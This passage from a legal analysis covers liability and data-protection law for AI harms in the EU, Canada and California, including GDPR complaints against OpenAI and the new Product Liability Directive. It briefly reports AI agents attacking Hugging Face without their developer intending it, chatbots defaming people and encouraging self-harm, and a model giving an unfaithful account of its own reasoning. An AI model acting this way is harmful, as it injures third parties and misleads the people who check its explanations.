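No regulator appears to have decided either of noyb's complaints. The Austrian regulator tried to arrange a settlement in May 2024, and OpenAI sent Schrems a further reply that noyb considered incomplete, according to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The case then went to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European headquarters, because the GDPR lets the regulator in a company's main EU location take the lead. noyb had tried to keep Holmen's case in Norway by arguing that OpenAI's Dublin office had no real power over the model. It had found only 22 employees there on LinkedIn, mostly in sales and customer support. The Irish regulator still took the lead, and noyb listed the case as pending 20 months after filing it.

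A court also annulled the best-known European penalty over jurisdiction. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 for, among other things, training ChatGPT on personal data without a legal basis, as The Decoder reported. The court, in Rome, annulled the fine in March 2026. According to *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*, it did so because Ireland had become responsible for regulating the company, and it did not rule that OpenAI's practices were lawful. It has taken years in these cases to settle which authority may hold OpenAI to account, even though nobody disputes that it runs ChatGPT.

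Canadian regulators got further, though under different laws. In May 2026 the federal, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta regulators found that OpenAI had failed to give people adequate ways to access, correct and delete their data in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) adds that the company had never assessed how accurate its models were about individuals in general. Yet a co-founder had said in an interview that factuality was the company's "biggest concern" before it released ChatGPT.

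The investigators based that criticism on what OpenAI had tested and what it had told users, so they did not need to trace any false answer. The federal regulator accepted the company's newer measures, including a tool that masks personal details in training data, and declared the matter conditionally resolved. The regulators in British Columbia and Alberta did not, because their provinces' laws require consent that OpenAI never obtained from the people whose data it had collected online.

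### The right to an explanation

Schrems wanted to know where a date came from, but the GDPR also lets people ask how an automated decision about them was made. In one case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated the customer's credit as too poor. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (summarised in its *Automated credit assessment*, 2025) that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how.

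Handing over the algorithm is not enough, and a complex formula isn't either, as the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen points out. The Court suggested telling the customer how different data would have changed the result, for instance that one unpaid bill instead of three would have been acceptable. Goethals and colleagues want this kind of counterfactual explanation for generative AI. If the company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

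The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, so a merely plausible one, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the 1, would not be enough. But the Court did not ask for a complete account of the system, so Suzuki and Wang's theorem does not make the Court's standard impossible to meet.

This right covers decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in one respect, because it also covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output. The person affected can ask whoever used the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision. But the article applies only to systems that the Act lists as high-risk, such as those intended for recruitment or credit scoring. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed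 the main duties for those systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it may already apply, but it will probably be of little use until they take effect.

Most chatbot answers don't trigger the right to an explanation under either law because they aren't decisions about anyone. When ChatGPT called Holmen a murderer, nobody refused him a loan or a job. Even a rejected job applicant may have no right to an explanation. If an employer asks ChatGPT about a scientist, reads that she lied about her doctorate and rejects her, a person has made the decision, and a general chatbot probably doesn't become a high-risk recruitment system just because one employer consulted it. If the employer had instead used recruitment software that sent every application to a language model and rejected candidates automatically, she could demand an explanation under the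 GDPR now, and probably under Article 86 from December 2027.

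## Liability laws for harms whose cause is hard to prove

Even with a right to an explanation, a person injured by an AI system usually has to sue for compensation, and she may lose because she cannot prove how the system went wrong. A new EU law on defective products requires courts to presume a defect, or its link to an injury, in some cases where the technology makes proof too difficult. The law covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

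### Software, information and horseradish

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces one from 1985. Like the old law, it imposes strict liability on manufacturers. Its definition of a product explicitly includes software, which the old definition left in doubt. Software is covered whether or not the customer pays for it, and whether it runs on the customer's phone or on the company's servers. If the developer is outside the EU, an injured customer can also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds an exempt model into its own product is liable for the model's defects.

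The directive originally covered products marketed after 9 December, while the old law covers those marketed before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on that day. A correction in May 2026 fixed this. Chatbots already on the market stay under the old law until an update changes them substantially, for instance by creating a hazard that the company did not foresee in its first risk assessment.

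The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) says that AI systems are software and their providers are manufacturers. But it also says that information is not a product, so the law does not apply to the content of an e-book. The EU's Court of Justice had taken a similar view of the old directive in *VI v KRONE* (2021), when it held that bad advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian newspaper had told readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction.

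A chatbot company could say that its answers are advice of the same kind. The claimant could reply that she is complaining about the software that produced the answer, and that the preamble recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". The preamble also treats the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as a component of that system, although traffic data are plainly information. And the newspaper printed one text for all its readers, whereas an app that works out a dose from a patient's weight is performing a function, much as a medical device does. For such an app, the claimant seems to have the better argument. A general chatbot that repeats a home remedy is closer to the newspaper, and courts will have to decide where the line falls. (American judges face a similar problem in claims over defective design.)

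### A claim over a wrong dose

Suppose a father asks a health app how much of a liquid fever medicine to give his daughter. The right dose for her weight is 5 millilitres, but the app's answer, generated by a language model, is 15. He gives her that much, and during the night she has a seizure that leaves her with lasting brain damage. Both a fever and an overdose of this imaginary medicine can cause seizures, though an overdose rarely does.

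The daughter, with her father acting for her, has to prove that the app was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She can prove the damage with her hospital records. To prove the defect and the causal link, she can seek evidence from the company under Article 9. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as a screenshot of the answer and the leaflet with the correct dose, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. She could ask for the conversation log, the system prompt, any test results on dosage questions and earlier complaints about wrong doses.

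The court can make the company present all this in an understandable form, and the preamble to the European Union's law adds that the company may have to compile new documents to do so. Handing over a hard drive of model weights would therefore not be enough. The company cannot refuse because the material contains trade secrets, though the judge can restrict who sees them. The company can also ask for evidence from the family, such as the father's other messages to the app.

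Article 10 then lists the situations in which the court must presume part of her case.

| What the court presumes | What has to be true first |
|---|---|
| A defect | The company failed to disclose relevant evidence |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage |
| The causal link | The product is defective, and the damage is typical of such a defect |
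| A defect, the causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and what the court is to presume is likely |

The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes, which recalls the falling barrel in *Byrne v Boadle*. An app's recommendation of three times the dose on the leaflet looks similar. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and people can surely expect more of an app sold for health advice than of a general chatbot. This counts against an argument the company might make, that one wrong number is not a malfunction because language models are known to make mistakes. Telling parents to check with a doctor would not be enough, because under the preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

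If the judge still hesitates, the daughter can rely on the rule in the last row of the table. The directive's preamble counts a case as excessively difficult if the claimant would have to explain "the inner workings of an AI system". She has to argue, but not prove, that her case is like that, and the company can dispute it. She must also show that a defect is likely. An expert could put her father's question to the same version of the app 1,000 times. If 30 of the answers gave a dangerous dose, that would be good evidence that the product is unsafe, although it wouldn't explain why the model wrote 15.

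Whether the overdose caused the seizure is a medical question. Because such seizures are rare, the court cannot presume the link on the ground that the damage is typical. But the preamble mentions the link between a medicine and the onset of an illness as something that may be too complex to prove, so she can rely on the last row again. If her doctors think there is a 60 per cent chance that the overdose caused the seizure, that would not be enough for a German judge, who normally has to be convinced of a fact. It should be enough under the directive if "likely" means more probable than not, but the text does not define the word. In Ireland, where civil courts already decide on the balance of probabilities, this presumption may change little.

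### How the company can defend itself

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. A blood sample taken at the hospital might show a normal level of the medicine, which would suggest that the father gave less than he remembers. The log might show that he typed in the wrong weight, or that the app displayed 5, not 15. A neurologist might find signs of an earlier brain injury. The directive does not specify how strong such evidence has to be. But it would not help the company to say only that nobody knows why the model wrote 15, because that uncertainty is the reason for the presumption.

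A manufacturer also has a defence if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. Under the preamble, the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not the company's own knowledge. Developers will find this defence hard to use for invented facts and wrong numbers, because researchers have studied these errors for years and a test with a few thousand dosage questions would reveal them. It might help with a kind of failure that nobody had yet seen.

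The preamble says that a manufacturer that gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the resulting harm, contrary to what Matthias argued about learning machines. A company also cannot avoid liability by blaming a later update that was within its control.

Some other arguments that AI companies have used in American courts would fail here. A contract cannot exclude liability under the European Union's directive, so the app's terms of use are no defence. The court can reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, for instance if an adult takes the dose himself without reading the leaflet. But the daughter still receives the full amount if her father was careless, because he is a third party, and under the directive a third party's conduct cannot reduce compensation.

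According to the preamble, a court may treat a product as defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This could matter more for AI than for most goods, because bottles from one batch can differ, while everyone using a given version of a model uses the same weights. A finding for this girl might therefore help every other family that used that version, at least if it had the same system prompt and safeguards.

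### Damage the directive does not cover

Only human beings can receive compensation under the directive, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, while property and data used for work are largely excluded. Damage to reputation is not among the harms covered, and the preamble states that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves.

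Most of the people in the disputes over false statements would therefore get nothing from this law. The Munich publishers are companies, and their complaint was about their reputation. Jake Moffatt lost only money. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT called a murderer, would need a doctor to certify that the accusation had damaged his health. All of them would have to rely on other laws, which the directive leaves intact. A family in the position of Adam Raine's would have a much better claim, because the directive covers death. The court would still have to decide whether ChatGPT's answers were information or the output of a defective product.

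The law also does little about accidents during testing. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim was a company. A developer also has a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service.

### Most countries were not ready

A directive requires governments to change their laws, and claimants can't normally rely on it directly against a company. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished changing their laws. Twelve countries had drafts, and Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. If a country misses the deadline of 9 December, its courts have to interpret existing law in line with the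 directive as far as they can, but this may not allow them to apply a new presumption.

The directive is meant to make the rules the same everywhere, but the drafts already differ. Finland and Sweden use milder wording than "excessive difficulties", so claimants there may find the last presumption easier to obtain, though Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this. Finland also keeps its rule that a manufacturer is liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered, which the directive permits. Disclosure may be the biggest change in countries where courts rarely order it. In many of them, a company's correspondence with its in-house lawyers is not confidential, so a claimant might obtain the kind of emails Robby Starbuck needs from Google. Another firm, Covington (2025), expects the directive to lead to more claims.

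### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people whose claims depend on fault. It would have applied to any kind of damage that national law compensates, so it could have covered discrimination and, in many countries, damage to reputation. Claimants could have invoked it against an AI system's developer and against businesses that used the system carelessly.

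Its main provision was a presumption about one link in the chain. Take again the scientist who loses a job because a chatbot falsely says that she lied about her doctorate. She would have had to prove three things:

1. The company broke a duty of care meant to prevent this kind of damage, for instance by ignoring her earlier complaint.
2. It was reasonably likely that this failure had influenced the chatbot's answer.
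3. The answer had cost her the job.

The court could then have presumed that the failure caused the answer, unless the company showed otherwise. A claimant would struggle to prove that link without understanding the model.

The proposal would have done less than its name suggests. The claimant would still have had to prove fault, which is often the hardest part, and that the answer had harmed her. She could have asked a court to order disclosure only for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, which most chatbots are not. For other systems, the presumption would have applied only if the judge thought the link excessively difficult to prove. The proposal would have helped someone in Starbuck's position somewhat, but it would not have given them access to the company's emails.

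In February 2025 the Commission announced that it saw no prospect of agreement on the proposal, and withdrew the text later that year. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. Axel Voss, the German centre-right politician steering the proposal through the European Parliament, objected at the time.

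The argument resumed after the attack on Hugging Face. In a debate in October 2026, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and asked for a law that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. Stanciuc reports that even Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

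The phone charger is a weak example, because someone injured by defective software will be able to claim under the Product Liability Directive. Kokalari's reply is no better, because the AI Act lets regulators investigate and fine companies, but the fines go to the public purse and not to the victim. A better argument against reviving the proposal is that national courts may manage without it, as the Munich court did with Google's false overviews. But that was one court's interim order, and people in 26 other countries depend on different rules. The disagreement doesn't quite follow party lines. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, lists Voss alongside van Sparrentak and the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei among the politicians who see gaps in the law.

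### Records that have to exist first

A court can order a company to disclose only evidence that it has. If the health app deletes every conversation after 30 days, the log may be gone by the time the girl's father finds a lawyer. It is then unclear whether the company has failed to disclose evidence, because the log was no longer at its disposal.

The AI Act partly deals with this by requiring high-risk systems to record events automatically while they operate. Both the provider and the business that uses the system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The preamble to the Product Liability Directive says that a product without a legally required means of logging should be presumed defective, so a company can't improve its position in court by building a system that records nothing.

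This protection has large gaps, however. An injured person has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who is liable, so a company could lawfully delete a log long before the deadline. The logging duties, like the other main duties for high-risk systems, will not start until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A general chatbot is usually not classed as high-risk, even if people ask it about medicines.

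Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have other duties. They must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested each model, and publish a summary of the content they trained it on. Developers have had to do this for new models since August 2025, and have until August 2027 for older ones. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and Uuk told Jahangir that it has already sent companies requests for information.

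The public summary describes collections of data rather than individual documents. On the official template, developers list the main datasets and the websites that supplied the most text, so a newspaper could learn that a developer had copied its site. But the girl's father could not find out whether the model got the wrong dose from a particular page. The technical documentation would be more useful to him because it covers testing, but it goes to regulators and to businesses that build on the model, so he would need a court order to see it.

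### California removes an excuse

California has kept its existing burden of proof. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under this section, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still present any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of another person or entity.

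The bill's author calls it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems more accurate. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, acknowledges that no defendant is known to have used the excuse successfully. Its only example of an attempt is Air Canada's, taken from a news report that presents Christopher Rivers's interpretation of the airline's argument as the airline's own words.

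Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill because they feared that courts would read it as barring all evidence about the AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The final text explicitly allows evidence on those three points. A developer therefore cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but can still argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen such harm. The law thus rejects Matthias's conclusion but still lets defendants argue for most of his premises.

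AB 316 could still matter in at least two situations. First, a company whose AI agent had done something bizarre might otherwise have argued that the agent's act broke the chain of causation, as another person's unforeseeable act sometimes does. Second, AB 316 should stop a company from reducing the damages it owes for pain and suffering by blaming the AI. In negligence cases, California makes each defendant pay those damages only in proportion to its own share of the fault. If a jury could assign 40 per cent of the fault to the AI, a claimant awarded $1 million for her suffering would collect $600,000 from the company and could not collect the rest from the AI.

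Krell said that AI had coaxed children into self-harm and suicide. Her law does little to settle such cases, because the companies mainly argue that the user, not the AI, made the decision.

### The SAFE AI Act draft

Some members of Congress want to go further. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan proposed a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The following month, three other representatives published an outline of a broader bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). The outline became a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

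That describes the attack on Hugging Face very well, since OpenAI did not intend it and Hugging Face was a third party. If the clause means that the developer pays however careful it was, it would be enough to establish that the agents were OpenAI's and what damage they had done, without discovering why they had acted as they did. The clause fits the chatbot cases less well, because Adam Raine was a user rather than a third party, and the gunman, not ChatGPT, acted at Florida State University.

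The draft is far from taking effect. Only one of its backers, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican, and Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law.

### Who should pay when nobody can tell

The main argument for helping claimants is that the company has most of the information. Opponents answer that a presumption of causation makes companies pay for harm they did not cause. This will sometimes happen, but under a high standard of proof, people whom a company did harm can lose because they cannot prove it.

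If 100 children like the girl with the seizure each had a loss of €100,000 and a 60 per cent chance that the app was responsible, the app would on average have harmed 60 of them, but nobody could say which. If courts demand near certainty, the company pays nothing, and the 60 children it harmed get no compensation. If courts presume that the app was responsible, the company pays €10 million, of which €4 million is for seizures that the fever caused. Paying every child 60 per cent of her loss, which the directive does not provide for, would bring the total to the correct €6 million, though each child would receive too much or too little.

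The figures change if the company can investigate. Suppose it could check its logs against the hospital's blood tests for €10,000 a case, and that this would clear it in 30 of the 40 cases where the fever was to blame. When the children bear the burden of proof, the company has no reason to spend the money, because it wins anyway. When the court presumes the link, the company spends €1 million to save €3 million, and only ten families receive money for something the app did not do. The best argument for a rebuttable presumption seems to be that it gives the job of investigating to whoever can do it most cheaply. A company that expects such claims also has a reason to save old versions of its models and keep better logs than the law requires.

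The argument is weaker if no investigation could establish whether the app caused the harm. The presumption then only moves the loss from the child to the company, which will pass it on to customers through its prices. That may still be fair, because thousands of users can bear a loss more easily than one family. But if the app gives many parents better advice than they would otherwise get, and the extra €4 million drives it off the market, other children may be worse off.

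Lawsuits also cost money whoever wins. The California Senate Rules Committee estimates the staff cost of one day in court at about $10,500, and warns that public agencies that use AI may face higher insurance premiums. Large developers can afford such costs more easily than small ones. The EU's directive gives small software firms some relief by letting a manufacturer that uses their software agree not to reclaim compensation from them.

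The directive does not fully reverse the burden of proof, and its preamble states that it is meant to avoid doing so. The claimant still has to show that her version is likely, and the company can still prove her wrong. Whether courts keep to that balance depends largely on how readily they accept that a case is too difficult to prove. If they accept this for every claim about a language model because nobody can read the weights, the exception will become the norm in AI cases. It would be better for courts to ask what the claimant needs to prove. In the girl's case, nobody would have to read the weights to find out whether the app was unsafe, because repeated tests could show that. The seizure would be hard to explain even if the wrong dose had come from a misprinted leaflet.
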